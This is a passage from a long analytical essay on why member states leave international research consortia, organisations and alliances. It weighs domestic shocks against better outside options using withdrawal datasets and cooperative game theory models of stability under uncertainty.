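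In the three-member example, a domestic shock can lead to an absence that outlasts it. Suppose C leaves because of a domestic quarrel unrelated to the consortium, and its firms lose contracts that made up 3.5 of its benefit of 8. When the quarrel ends, rejoining would bring C a benefit of 4.5 for a subscription of 5, so C now does better outside, but only because it left. An analyst who looked only at the decision not to rejoin would miss the quarrel that made C leave.

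Britain's alternative was worse than ministers had hoped. They expected to keep working with ITER from outside and asked for an arrangement like Australia's, but in 2024 the EU insisted that Britain also join a Euratom research scheme. Andrew Bowie, the minister responsible for nuclear energy, had told New Scientist that staying out was "a practical decision" and not an ideological one (*UK spurns European invitation to join ITER nuclear fusion project*).

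Bowie's party lost power in July 2024, and the Labour government has not reversed the decision. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *A New Energy Revolution* (2026) promises more than £2.5 billion for fusion over five years. In September 2026 the department announced that Britain would sign fusion agreements with the United States. This continuity suggests that Bowie's account was more than a partisan defence of Brexit, although Labour may also have wanted to avoid reopening arguments about Europe.

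Britain was still outside Euratom's programme in March 2026. According to *Research and innovation* (Evroux, 2026), the proposed programme for 2028 to 2032 would allow Britain to join. If the EU offers better access to contracts and the same governing party accepts, the return will support the outside-option view. If a new government rejoins on much the same terms, domestic politics will be the stronger explanation.

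### What the tests can settle

| Test | Germany leaves the SKA | United States leaves ITER | Britain leaves Euratom | Britain stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better outside option beforehand | Domestic | Not settled | Domestic | Outside option |
| Better terms would have worked | Leans domestic | Not settled | Domestic | Outside option |
| Unrelated commitments cut | Not settled | Not settled | Domestic | Outside option |
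| Destination of the money | Leans domestic | Not settled | Not settled | Outside option |
| Change before a return | Not settled | Leans outside option | No return yet | Leans outside option |

Adding up the entries in a column would give a misleading score, because some tests are stronger than others. For example, if governments cut unrelated commitments in 60 per cent of exits with domestic causes but in only 20 per cent of exits for a better option, finding such cuts would triple the odds of a domestic cause. Nobody has estimated the real percentages. The tests also overlap, since a government with no better alternative is unlikely to spend the money on one.

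The reason for the American withdrawal from ITER is mostly unsettled because two plausible causes were present throughout. The reactor was too expensive for its partners, and Congress was cutting fusion research at home. Better evidence about where the money went might separate them. The decision would look like a judgement about ITER if Congress moved the funds into other fusion work, and more like a loss of interest in fusion if the money left the field altogether.

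### How public evidence distorts the comparison

Governments choose their public reasons for leaving with an audience in mind. A departing member usually wants to keep working with its former partners, and blaming its own finances offends them less than criticising the project. The partners may prefer this explanation too. After Germany's announcement, the SKA's governing organisation said that the decision "by no means reflects a lack of confidence in the SKA project". This may have been true, but the organisation was looking for countries to pay for construction and would have had reason to say it even if it were false.

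At home, ministers would rather announce something better than admit a loss. In 2023, the British government presented its fusion programme as "cutting-edge" and in line with what the industry wanted. The European Commission said Britain had judged its industry's long absence to be irreversible. Both statements fit the outside-option view, but the government emphasised a better alternative, while the Commission emphasised that membership had lost its value. Ian Chapman, who ran the UK Atomic Energy Authority, welcomed the certainty the decision brought, but ITER also quoted him as saying there was "a huge amount that we would benefit from being in ITER".

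Disputes that members settle quietly distort the evidence in a different way. Suppose 50 members consider leaving because they have better outside options, and another 50 because of domestic shocks. If side payments keep 80 per cent of the first group but only 20 per cent of the second, 10 members leave for better options and 40 because of domestic shocks. Someone who studied only the exits would attribute 80 per cent of them to domestic politics, although the two causes led equal numbers of members to consider leaving.

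The percentages are invented, but the direction of the bias is probably right wherever concessions are better at keeping members who have outside offers than members who face trouble at home. Confidential talks increase the bias because they hide the cases in which concessions worked. A member that privately shows its partners a better offer and gets a lower subscription may leave no public trace except a revised table of contributions, whereas a minister who announces an exit without consulting anyone gets protests, petitions and press coverage.

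Documents written before a decision would help with both problems. For Germany, the most useful would be the research ministry's ranking of its projects in the months before Schütte's letter. For the United States, it would be the instructions its negotiators had when the cheaper reactor was still under discussion.

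## What large datasets of withdrawals show

In each of the disputed cases a member left, or tried to, so they can't show how often governments stayed after a similar budget crisis, election or change in outside options. That requires data on members that stayed as well as those that left, which researchers have compiled for international organisations and military alliances. Few of the organisations are technology consortia, so the results apply to consortia only indirectly.

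### Who leaves international organisations

In 2019 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas published the first systematic study of withdrawals. It covered 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals from 1945 to 2014, with one observation per member of each organisation per year. They tested nine possible causes, grouped into domestic politics, features of the organisation, and geopolitics.

Geopolitical causes had the largest effects. A state was more likely to leave if its preferences, estimated from UN votes, diverged from those of other members, or if a leading member had recently left (an effect called contagion). Democracies left more often than other states, but organisations made up mostly of democracies lost fewer members. Nationalism had no significant effect.

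*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) reanalysed the same data and added measures of how much authority each organisation has over its members. The table converts some of the paper's estimates into effects on the odds that a state leaves in a given year, with 95 per cent confidence intervals based on the paper's standard errors.

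| Condition | Odds of leaving multiplied by | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| State is one point further from the other members in UN votes | 2.9 | 2.1 to 4.0 |
| Largest economy in the organisation left the year before | 21 | 7 to 63 |
| Government moved between left, centre and right | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 |
| A party in the country stresses national or ethnic identity | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| Organisation takes binding decisions by majority vote | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.6 |

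Neither a change in the government's orientation nor nationalism, the two domestic conditions, has a significant effect. But the intervals are wide, and a change in orientation could do anything from reducing the odds of withdrawal by a quarter to nearly tripling them. These data are therefore weak evidence against the domestic view.

The intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild counted 188 in 162,127 observations, or one for every 860 years of membership. The true rate may be lower, perhaps one for every 2,200 years, since Weyrauch reports that some models in the 2019 study used about 420,000 observations. At these rates, a consortium with 20 members would lose one about every 43 to 110 years. CERN never had more than 20 members before 2009 and lost two in its first 55 years, which is a higher rate, but two departures are too few to conclude much from.

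Many consortia make some decisions by majority vote, which might affect whether members leave. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that a government that can be outvoted may have to carry out policies its voters dislike, and they found that the effect of majority voting on withdrawal was concentrated in democracies. One of their examples is Britain, which left UNESCO in 1985 after most other members rejected its proposals for reform.

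Later work casts doubt on this result. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) note in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* that Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship between an organisation's authority and withdrawals. Dijkstra and Ghassim also counted the other organisations working in the same field and region, which is about as close as any of these studies comes to measuring outside options. Members criticised an organisation less in public when it had more of these competitors. One might have expected more criticism if competitors gave members a credible alternative. Perhaps dissatisfied members turn to a competitor instead of complaining, or perhaps the number of organisations is a poor measure of whether any of them would be a good substitute.

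### The dispute over nationalism

In a 2019 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested seven measures of nationalism, covering the executive, the government as a whole and the opposition. All seven came from a database that classifies parties by their platforms, and none had a significant effect on withdrawal. They also read the reasons states gave publicly for leaving, and fewer than 3 per cent mentioned anything related to nationalism.

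The political scientist Seung-Whan Choi objected that a leader can be more nationalist than his party's platform. As an example of what such leaders do, he cited President Trump's 2020 announcement that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. Choi replaced the platform measures with one from V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate countries' politics, and found that nationalism made withdrawal more likely.

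In their reply, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas pointed out that the V-Dem measure also covers the cabinet, the ministries and senior civil servants, so it doesn't isolate the leader. Their more serious objection was that the experts rate each year after it has ended. An expert who rates 2019 in 2020 already knows whether the country left an organisation in 2019, and may call the government nationalist partly because of it. Nationalism would then predict withdrawal only because withdrawal had affected the rating. Parties write their platforms beforehand, so the platform measures avoid this problem.

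This is a good reason to distrust Choi's estimate, but it doesn't show that nationalism has no effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas called the timing of the ratings a likely explanation for his result, but they didn't show that ratings rise after a withdrawal. Their own measures may also be too crude to detect an effect, because a platform can be years out of date or contain little about foreign policy.

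They were reassured that contagion still had the largest effect in Choi's analysis, and that the effect of nationalism could not be distinguished statistically from that of preference divergence. But the second finding seems to support Choi's argument, because if preference divergence is one of the main causes of withdrawal and nationalism matters about as much, then nationalism is a main cause too.

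The dispute has little bearing on most of the domestic causes that matter for consortia. Nationalism did not drive Hahn's attempt to take Austria out of CERN or congressional leaders' cut to the ITER payment. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas controlled for economic growth and unemployment in additional tests, but these are poor guides to what a science ministry can spend. Austria's science budget, for example, grew during the 2009 recession.

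### What preference divergence and contagion are evidence of

The 2019 study classes preference divergence as a geopolitical cause, but the divergence may have domestic origins. Suppose an election brings in a government whose UN votes are half a point further from those of the other members. By Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's estimates, that shift raises the odds of withdrawal by about 70 per cent. Their model attributes the increase to preference divergence, although the election caused it. The estimate for a change of government covers only the election's other effects.

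This makes it hard to use the results to choose between the two views. A state may have moved away from the others because its voters chose a new government, because the other members changed their policies, or because new members joined. All three produce the same number in the data, but only the first is a domestic shock. The other two change what membership is worth without any change at home.

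Contagion is similarly ambiguous. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and by 2017 eight other states had followed: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a leading state's exit can reduce the benefits of cooperation for the remaining members. Suppose a state that pays 30 per cent of a project's cost leaves. If the cost stays the same, the others' subscriptions rise by 43 per cent. Any member whose benefit was less than 1.43 times its old subscription would now do better outside.

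But seven of the eight states belonged to the European Union, where many governments were cutting spending in those years, so they might have left even if Britain had stayed. Members can also threaten to leave because they share a grievance, without following one another. When the International Whaling Commission changed its quotas in 1959, several whaling states threatened to leave. Britain and Japan dropped their threats after the commission adjusted its policies, while the Netherlands left and came back in 1962.

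In their 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that contagion isn't the norm, and that most exits involve one state with a particular complaint about one organisation. This is compatible with the 2019 study. A leading state's exit can greatly increase the risk that others will leave, but leading states seldom leave, so their exits can explain only a few withdrawals. Even if such an exit multiplies the odds by 21, a typical member's chance of leaving in the following year would be only about 1 in 40.

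### Exits and returns since 1914

The dataset behind von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2025 book, *Exit from International Organizations*, goes back to 1914 and covers 198 states and 534 organisations. It contains 488 exits, of which 387 were withdrawals and the rest suspensions. The book reports no increase over time, although withdrawals were more frequent in a few periods.

From 1935 to 1940, the Axis powers and several other European and Latin American states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. From 1949 to 1952, the Soviet Union and its allies left bodies including the World Health Organization and UNESCO, and formed regional organisations of their own. A third peak came in 1979, when the revolution in Iran led to withdrawals from the Central Treaty Organization, a military alliance. The Soviet bloc's creation of alternatives is consistent with the outside-option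 view, whereas the Iranian revolution was a clear domestic shock. But most of the Eastern European governments that left around 1950 were also new, so domestic change may have mattered there too.

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's reanalysis gives only weak support to the idea that declining states leave more readily. States whose military capabilities had fallen were more likely to leave, but the effect was not significant. Their measure compares each year with the one before, so it may miss the slow decline that would give a government a reason to act early.

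The finding that about 90 per cent of threats come to nothing could mean that threats are mostly a way to bargain, or that leaders threaten to leave to please voters and then lose interest. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the abandoned threats won concessions.

About half of the states that withdraw later return, and the eventual share should be at least that high because some recent leavers have not had time to come back. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, states return when the organisation changes, when politics at home changes, or when they realise they asked for too much. The total therefore includes returns that support different explanations of why states leave.

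The two American returns to UNESCO, in 2003 and 2023, each fit both views. A change of party can't explain the 2003 return, because the country left under Ronald Reagan, a Republican, stayed out throughout the presidency of Bill Clinton, a Democrat, and rejoined under George W. Bush, another Republican. The remaining explanations are UNESCO's reforms, which changed the terms of membership, and the government's wish for support over Iraq, which had nothing to do with UNESCO.

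The second US absence from UNESCO followed elections more closely. The first Trump administration left, citing bias against Israel among other complaints, and President Biden rejoined. But the Biden administration also pointed to better management and finances at UNESCO, and did not want China to gain influence over global standards while the United States was away. If China's influence was growing, staying out had become worse for the United States, so a weaker outside option could also explain the return. The dataset records each absence only as a state leaving and coming back.

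### Military alliances

Research on alliances has tested international and domestic causes side by side. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) followed 304 bilateral alliances, formed between 1816 and 1989, until 2001. Their reasoning is close to that of core analysis. Both states must have thought the alliance worthwhile when they signed it, so if one ends it early, something that affects its value has probably changed.

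Leeds and Savun found that 105 of the alliances ended in violation, which includes cases where one side renounced the agreement before it was due to expire. In another 75, the allies negotiated new obligations to replace the old ones. The rest ran to their scheduled end, ended when a member lost its independence, or continued on essentially the same terms. The table shows how four changes affected the rate at which alliances ended early. Its figures for violation and renegotiation are converted from Leeds and Savun's coefficients.

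| Change | Any early end | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally's share of world power moved by more than 10 per cent | +88% | +154% | +30% (not significant) |
| An ally's political institutions changed | +53% | +76% | +15% (not significant) |
| External threat to an ally fell by more than 30 per cent | +62% | +37% (not significant) | +67% (weakly significant) |
| An ally formed a new alliance with another state | +226% | +119% | +520% |

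Leeds and Savun tested domestic and international changes together and found that both mattered. A 10 per cent shift in power raised the rate at which alliances ended early by 88 per cent, and a change in one ally's institutions raised it by 53 per cent. Together, the two changes would nearly triple the rate. These estimates do not show that power matters more, because their 95 per cent intervals overlap substantially (18 to 199 per cent for power and 6 to 123 per cent for institutions) and a 10 per cent shift in power is not comparable in size to a change of institutions. The effect of a lower threat is even less certain, because it is significant only under some definitions of a large fall in threat.

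A new alliance with another state is the closest equivalent to a better outside option. Leeds and Savun warn that the 226 per cent figure is probably misleading, because a state that already wants to leave an alliance may look for a new partner. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. New alliances increased renegotiation far more than violation, as core analysis would predict if the old ally preferred offering new terms to losing its partner. A change of institutions increased violation but had no clear effect on renegotiation, which fits the domestic view that better terms often can't keep a member.

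Other results fit this pattern less well. A shift in power changes what each ally could do alone, so it should also lead to renegotiation, but it significantly increased only violation. For institutional changes, the gap between violation and renegotiation could easily be due to chance. Leeds and Savun also note that their model generally predicts renegotiation poorly.

Their measure counts a domestic change only if it moves a country at least two points on an 11-point scale of democracy or autocracy. A coup or a new constitution might do that, but an ordinary election would not, and the changes that usually affect consortia are smaller. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied a more common kind of change. They identified new leaders who drew their support from different social groups than their predecessors,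 and compared these changes with what happened to bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001.

Changes in a government's supporters were associated with decisions to break alliances early in non-democracies, but had no effect in democracies. This is a problem for the domestic explanation of withdrawals from consortia, since Austria, Britain, Germany and the United States are all democracies. If the result applied to consortia, a new government with different supporters would be no more likely to withdraw than the old one.

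Leeds and Savun found that each democratic member reduced the rate at which alliances ended in violation by 55 per cent, but this finding may not carry over to consortia, because leaving a consortium is usually lawful. One explanation for the finding is that democratic governments are reluctant to break the law, which wouldn't stop a minister from giving notice under a withdrawal clause. This legal difference could also explain why democracies are more likely than other states to leave international organisations but less likely to violate alliances. Voters may also be less likely to punish a government for cutting a subscription than for abandoning an ally, because it is less conspicuous.

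Leeds and Savun's results on alliance design may be more relevant to consortia. Agreements that also covered non-military matters, such as trade or minority rights, ended in violation 62 per cent less often. A state that broke one of these agreements risked losing the non-military benefits too. In core analysis, linking several issues can increase what the members produce together and give them more ways to make side payments.

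The rate of violation doubled with each step up a three-level scale of peacetime military coordination, the opposite of what Leeds and Savun expected. They had no clear explanation, but suggested that some ambitious agreements fail early in disputes over how to carry them out. Their example is a 1980 alliance in which Syria and Libya planned to merge their armed forces completely. A joint fighter project might be vulnerable for the same reason, because two companies have to agree on one design. But governments know something about their partners when they choose how closely to coordinate, so the coordination itself may not cause the violations.

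### What the datasets leave out

Hardly any of the consortium cases would appear in these datasets, partly because several of the projects were not formal organisations. Germany, for example, left the Square Kilometre Array before the project had one. The 2019 study also excludes states that withhold contributions or leave a single project while remaining members of the organisation, so it would not count the missing American payment to ITER.

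Counting withdrawals from treaties gives a much larger total. Weyrauch cites research by Helfer, who found more than 1,500 between 1945 and 2004, compared with about 200 exits in the 2019 study over a slightly longer period. Many treaties have no organisation attached, so the larger group would include technology projects that run under a simple agreement.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected their cases mainly from news reports, because organisations have no common register of membership changes. They take the press coverage as a sign that exits are important. Relying on news reports also makes the dataset more likely to miss a quiet departure from a small technical body than an exit after a public quarrel with a UN agency. If quiet departures are more often about money, the data will understate the role of budgets.

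UN votes are also a weak measure of what membership is worth because they give each state one position per year, which is the same for every organisation it belongs to. When Canada left three organisations after its austerity budget, its position was the same for those three as for the ones it stayed in. Only the other members' average position varied, and among organisations with nearly universal membership it would have varied very little. Preference divergence may therefore help identify which states are likely to leave an organisation, but it is much less useful for predicting which organisation they will leave.

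None of these studies measures a member's contribution, the contracts its firms receive, or what a group of members could do without the rest, so no one can calculate from them whether a coalition could have blocked the agreement. Their subject categories are also too coarse. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild divide organisations into political, economic and security bodies, so a particle physics laboratory would have to count as one of the three.

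Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals generally do not make an organisation more likely to collapse, though the departure of founding members does. The exit of economically powerful members was associated with better survival, perhaps because it prompted reforms or left a more united membership. But the study counts an organisation as alive as long as it has three members, keeps its secretariat and holds a plenary meeting at least once in ten years. A consortium could therefore count as alive even if it had no money to finish building its reactor.

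The organisational data also end before the American withdrawals announced in January 2026. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas told Duck of Minerva that future exits may differ from the historical pattern. Their dataset contains three or four withdrawals a year, and the United States alone would exceed that even if it completed only the few announced exits from formal intergovernmental organisations.

There seems to be no comparable dataset of withdrawals from research facilities or arms programmes. Compiling one would be worthwhile, but it would have to cover more than completed withdrawals. Researchers who followed 50 projects with eight members each for 20 years would have 8,000 years of membership but, at the rates found for international organisations, only four to nine withdrawals. That is too few to separate the effects of budgets, elections and outside options. They would also need to record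 reduced contributions, missed payments, threats to leave and revised terms, all of which are more common, along with the alternatives each government had at the time.

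## How to put political shocks into core analysis

Statistical studies of withdrawal mostly treat domestic and international changes as separate causes. Core analysis can combine them. An analyst can adjust the coalition values to reflect an election or a budget crisis, then calculate how large a concession would keep the affected member, or find that no concession the other members could accept would be enough.

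### Three ways a shock can enter

Some shocks change what coalitions can produce. Suppose a new government in A bans exports of a component that only A makes, except to projects in which A takes part. Before the ban, B and C could produce 6 without A, but now they can produce perhaps only 3. The agreement (5, 4, 3) remains in the core, because B and C have even less reason to leave. But A's highest possible share rises from 6 to 9, so A's partners should expect it to ask for more.

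Other shocks change only how one government values its share. The project works as well as before, but a finance ministry short of money counts the subscription as a bigger cost, or a new minister cares less about physics. This also lowers coalition values, but only for coalitions in which that government helps to run the project. Its partners may be able to make up the loss.

A shock can also make a member leave regardless of the terms it is offered. Britain's departure from Euratom came close to this. The analyst then has to remove the member from the game and work out what the others can achieve without it.

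A large enough change in a government's valuation is effectively a removal. If a government would need a payment of 50 to stay in a project worth 12, the project can't generate enough value to keep it.

### How large a shock the members can absorb

Suppose a shock lowers C's payoff by 3.5 in any coalition that runs the project. C runs no project on its own, so its value alone stays at 0. The table also shows a shock of 5.

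| Coalition | No shock | Shock of 3.5 | Shock of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | 8.5 | 7 |
| A and B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A and C | 7 | 3.5 | 2 |
| B and C | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Any member alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the shock of 3.5, C's old share of 3 is worth −0.5 to it, so it leaves, and A and B have 8 between them instead of 9. But the three together could still produce 8.5. If A paid C 0.4 and B paid C 0.2, the shares would be (4.6, 3.8, 0.1). A and B would have 8.4 together, more than the 8 they would get without C, and C would be slightly better off than if it left. Better terms could therefore have prevented an exit caused by a domestic shock.

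With a shock of 5, C would need at least 2 to stay, and its membership is worth only 1 to A and B. Its exit is efficient because it raises the total from 7 to 8. The core of the three-member game is empty, but A and B can now form a stable pair. When v(AB) was 11.5, C could tempt A away from B. With the shock, A and C could produce only 2 together, so C has nothing to offer A.

More generally, C leaves on the old terms if the shock is greater than 3, and A and B can offer C enough to stay if the shock is no greater than 4. Better terms can therefore prevent an exit only when the shock is between 3 and 4. If shocks were spread evenly from 0 to 10, C would leave on the old terms after 70 per cent of them, and better terms could prevent only one in seven of those exits. This is one reason exits after domestic shocks may be hard to prevent even when the other members are willing to offer better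 terms.

The range from 3 to 4 exists because C adds 4 to what A and B could produce without it but receives only 3. A member that receives much less than it contributes can leave after a fairly small shock, even though its partners would lose if it left. Giving C the full 4 would close the gap, but A and B would then gain nothing from C's membership.

A and B may also not know how large the shock is. They would pay up to 1 to keep C, so C has a reason to report a shock close to 4 even if it has suffered none. CERN's two-thirds vote on reduced contributions partly checks this. Its ordinary formula, based on national income, is harder to manipulate but would not adjust contributions when a new minister has different priorities.

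### Judging an agreement before and after the shock

The members usually sign before they know whether a shock will come. Suppose they expect the shock of 3.5 with a probability of 0.2. There are then two states of the world, each with its own coalition values. In a model that Grabisch and Lorenzini review, Ieong and Shoham judged agreements both before and after the members learn which state they are in. If members care only about averages, an agreement passes the earlier test when

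E[x(S)] ≥ E[v(S)] for every coalition S

where E means the average over the states, weighted by probability. It passes the later test when

x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S in every state

On average, the full consortium produces 11.3, A and B produce 8, A and C produce 6.3, and B and C produce 5.3. If the shares are fixed and C bears the whole shock, C expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.3. A then expects 5 and B expects 4, so every pair expects 1 more inside the consortium than outside it. The agreement passes the test on expected values, but it fails when the shock comes, because C then gets −0.5 and would rather leave.

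Shares that depend on whether the shock occurs can pass both tests. The members could agree on (5, 4, 3) in normal times and (4.6, 3.8, 0.1) after the shock. Each division is in the core for its own situation, and no pair would be better off outside than with the average shares, (4.92, 3.96, 2.42).

| Agreement | C, no shock | C, shock | C on average | A and B on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, C must stay | 3 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 9 |
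| Fixed shares, C may leave | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| Adjusted shares | 3 | 0.1 | 2.42 | 8.88 |
| Permanent discount of 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 8.4 |

Adjusted shares make both sides slightly better off than fixed shares with freedom to leave. A and B could charge C for this protection in normal times, but C would pay very little because it can already limit its loss to 0 by leaving. An extra charge of 0.15 in normal times would reduce C's average to 2.3, and C would do better to keep the old terms and leave if the shock came.

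A permanent discount also keeps C in both states, and nobody has to verify whether a shock has occurred. However, C needs at least 0.5 more to stay during a shock, and A and B would have to pay that all the time, whereas the risk of losing C costs them only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on average. The discount is worth paying only if the shock is more likely than not.

Grabisch and Lorenzini question whether the later test should cover every state. Once the members know what has happened, only the actual state matters to them. If the test covered only that state, an agreement could pass it and still fail the test on expected values. But testing every state seems right for a treaty, because the drafters can't know which one will occur.

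### Promises that members adjust later

The earliest of these models came from Charnes and Granot in the 1970s. According to Grabisch and Lorenzini, it divides payment into two steps. Before the coalition values are known, members promise each other shares that add up to a chosen percentile of the uncertain total. Charnes and Granot preferred promises that minimise the highest probability that any coalition could get more than its promised amount. Once the true values are known, members adjust the payments to cause the fewest objections.

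The shock in the example is unlikely, so the median total is 12 and the members could promise (5, 4, 3). If the shock then reduces the total to 8.5, they need a rule for adjusting. Granot suggested keeping the promised ratios, which would give about (3.54, 2.83, 2.13). C would stay, but A and B would have only 6.4 between them and could get 8 by leaving. Sharing the loss in proportion would therefore drive out the two members that the shock had not affected, even though the rule sounds fair.

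Another option is the nucleolus, the division that minimizes the strongest complaint of any coalition, then the next strongest, and so on. It lies in the core whenever the core is not empty. After the shock it is (4.625, 3.625, 0.25), so A and B each pay C 0.375. Without the shock it is (5, 4, 3).

Suijs, Borm and colleagues later described an agreement by two numbers for each member, an average payment and a fraction of the risk. Each member receives its average payment plus its fraction of any difference between the actual and expected totals. The fixed shares in the example put all the risk on C. C would stay after the shock if A and B bore at least a seventh of the risk (about 14 per cent), but A and B would leave if they bore more than two sevenths (about 29 per cent). The adjusted shares put about 17 per cent on A and B, which is within this range. Small changes in who bears the risk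 can therefore determine whether a consortium survives.

### Fixed percentages and the robust core

Members may want a single formula for dividing the gains that works in every state, so that they don't have to renegotiate after each election. *Robust Newsvendor Games with Ambiguity in Demand Distributions* (Doan and Nguyen, 2016) studies retailers who order stock together without knowing demand. Each retailer receives a fixed percentage of the joint profit. The robust core contains the sets of percentages under which no group would gain by leaving in any state, however unlikely.

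The robust core of the example is empty because no percentage share for C meets the conditions both in normal times and after the shock. In normal times, C needs at least 1 of the 12, or 8.3 per cent, because otherwise A or B could gain by leaving with C. After the shock, A and B need 8 of the 8.5, which leaves C at most 5.9 per cent.

Doan and Nguyen's test resembles the Bondareva-Shapley condition, but replaces each coalition's value with the largest fraction of the total that the coalition could produce in any state. This fraction is 8/8.5 for A and B, reached after the shock, and 7/12 for A and C and 6/12 for B and C, both reached in normal times. If each pair works half the time, the test takes half the sum of these fractions, which is 1.012, just over the limit of 1.

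That is a narrow failure. Fixed percentages could withstand a shock of up to about 3.27, compared with 3 under the original fixed shares and 4 if members can choose a new division after each shock. Adjusting the terms therefore matters most for large shocks that still leave C worth keeping.

The robust core does not depend on how likely a shock is, so a one-in-a-million shock would empty it just as surely as one expected every other year. This caution makes sense for a consortium that could never replace a member, but it would rule out many agreements that governments could reasonably sign.

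### When nobody can enforce the promises

The test on expected values assumes that members keep their promises after learning which state they are in, which governments often can't guarantee. *Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty* (Habis and Herings, 2011) illustrates the problem with two cautious players and two equally likely states. Together the players produce 1 in either state, but in each state a different player could produce the whole 1 alone. Both would like to agree in advance to take half each. Once they know the state, the player who can produce 1 alone does better by leaving, so the agreement collapses.

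The weak sequential core allows only agreements that would hold without enforcement. The division in every state must be in that state's core. There must also be no coalition with its own plan that all its members prefer before the state is known and that would itself hold up in every state.

The adjusted shares in the example meet both conditions if the members care only about averages. After the shock, A and B would lose 1 if C left, so they have a reason to pay it 0.6 even if no court could make them. They could not credibly promise much more. If they had promised C a share of 1 after the shock, they would be left with 7.5 and would do better on their own. C can count on a share of at most 0.5 after the shock, however much it offers in return in normal times.

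Sometimes no agreement qualifies. In another of Habis and Herings's examples, three cautious players face two equally likely states, and the core of each state contains only one division, (10, 130, 10) in the first and (130, 10, 10) in the second. Players 1 and 2 could produce 140 together in either state, so they would rather leave and take 70 each than risk getting 10. They can't share the risk this way inside the full group, because in each state player 3 and the player whose core share is 130 could also produce 140 together and would leave instead.

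A weakness of the definition here is that it accounts for a member of the departing pair later leaving to act alone, but not for that member leaving to accept an outsider's offer. Player 3 could offer the lucky member of the pair more than 70 as soon as the state was known. The pair's plan is therefore less secure than the model assumes, much as A and B's partnership was when v(AB) rose to 11.5.

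Habis and Herings proved that a weak sequential core always exists if the game is convex in every state. The three-member example is not convex even without a shock, so this result doesn't apply, and the adjusted shares had to be checked directly against the conditions.

*Stochastic bankruptcy games*, by Habis and Herings, applies the same test to dividing money that falls short of what people are owed, when both the money and the claims are uncertain and may be correlated. Of the well-known division rules tested, only constrained equal awards was stable. This rule gives every claimant the same amount, capped at its claim. A consortium sharing out a budget shortfall faces a similar problem, and using a familiar formula doesn't guarantee that members will stay.

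### A lower bound on the probability of stability

Members might ask how likely their agreement is to hold, a test that falls between planning for the average case and planning for the worst. In *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on this probability. In their model, a telecoms operator and several service providers share the cost of computing equipment, and the providers' future revenues are uncertain. The consortium counts as stable with probability ν if one fixed percentage division would satisfy every coalition in a set of states whose total probability is at least ν.

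They first calculate a tolerance δ, such that the consortium is stable if every member's revenue stays within δ of its expected value. They then limit the chance that a member's revenue falls outside that range. If σ(i) is the standard deviation of member i's total revenue, the lower bound is the product, over all members, of

1 − min(σ(i)²/δ², 1)

The formula assumes that revenues have finite variances, that different members' revenues are independent of one another, and that the cost is known when members sign. A member's revenues in different periods may depend on each other. If they are independent across periods and bounded, a sharper version holds under the same assumptions.

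In the three-member example without the shock, δ is about 0.71. If each member's benefit varied independently, the lower bound on the probability would be about 78 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5. The actual probability could be much higher in either case, because the bound has to hold for every distribution with that variance.

Rare political shocks make the bound useless here. A shock of 3.5 with a probability of 0.2 gives C's benefit a standard deviation of 1.4, twice the tolerance, so the lower bound is 0. Yet the consortium is stable in the 80 per cent of cases where the shock doesn't occur. The method suits frequent, moderate changes in revenue better than elections whose effects are rare but large.

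Sakr and colleagues found something similar in their simulations. The bound reached 1 when the providers were of similar size, even with a lot of uncertainty, but it could be close to 0 when each provider's revenues depended strongly on their own past values. In such cases, the minimum probability that the investment would be profitable was still high. The corresponding figure in the example is about 98 per cent. But profitability is a weaker condition, because C would still leave on the original terms after the shock even though the consortium's total remains positive.

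Assuming independence between members is reasonable for service providers with different customers, but much less reasonable for governments that may face the same recession or war.

### Members who leave whatever the terms

If a shock removes a member, the chance that everyone stays falls quickly with time and with the number of members. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent risk of such a shock each year, independent across years and members. The probability that one member stays for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the probability that three members all stay is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. The table also covers lower risks and a consortium of seven, the number of parties to ITER.

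| Yearly risk per member | One member stays ten years | All three stay | All seven stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The lowest yearly risk is close to the rate found for international organisations, so a risk of 10 per cent would be very unusual. Even so, for three members to have a 90 per cent chance of staying together for ten years, each one's yearly risk would have to be below about 0.35 per cent.

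Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2012), in *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games*, worked out how such removals affect the core. Each player survives with a known, independent probability, and a coalition's value is the average of what its surviving members could achieve. They proved that a convex game with a non-empty core still has one when players can fail, and that the same holds for games in which each coalition either wins or loses. In win-or-lose games, lower reliability can also create a core where there was none.

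The three-member example belongs to neither class, but the calculation is short. If each member survives with a probability of 0.9, all three survive with a probability of 0.729, and each particular pair is left with a probability of 0.081. The full consortium is then worth

0.729 × 12 + 0.081 × (8 + 7 + 6) = 10.45

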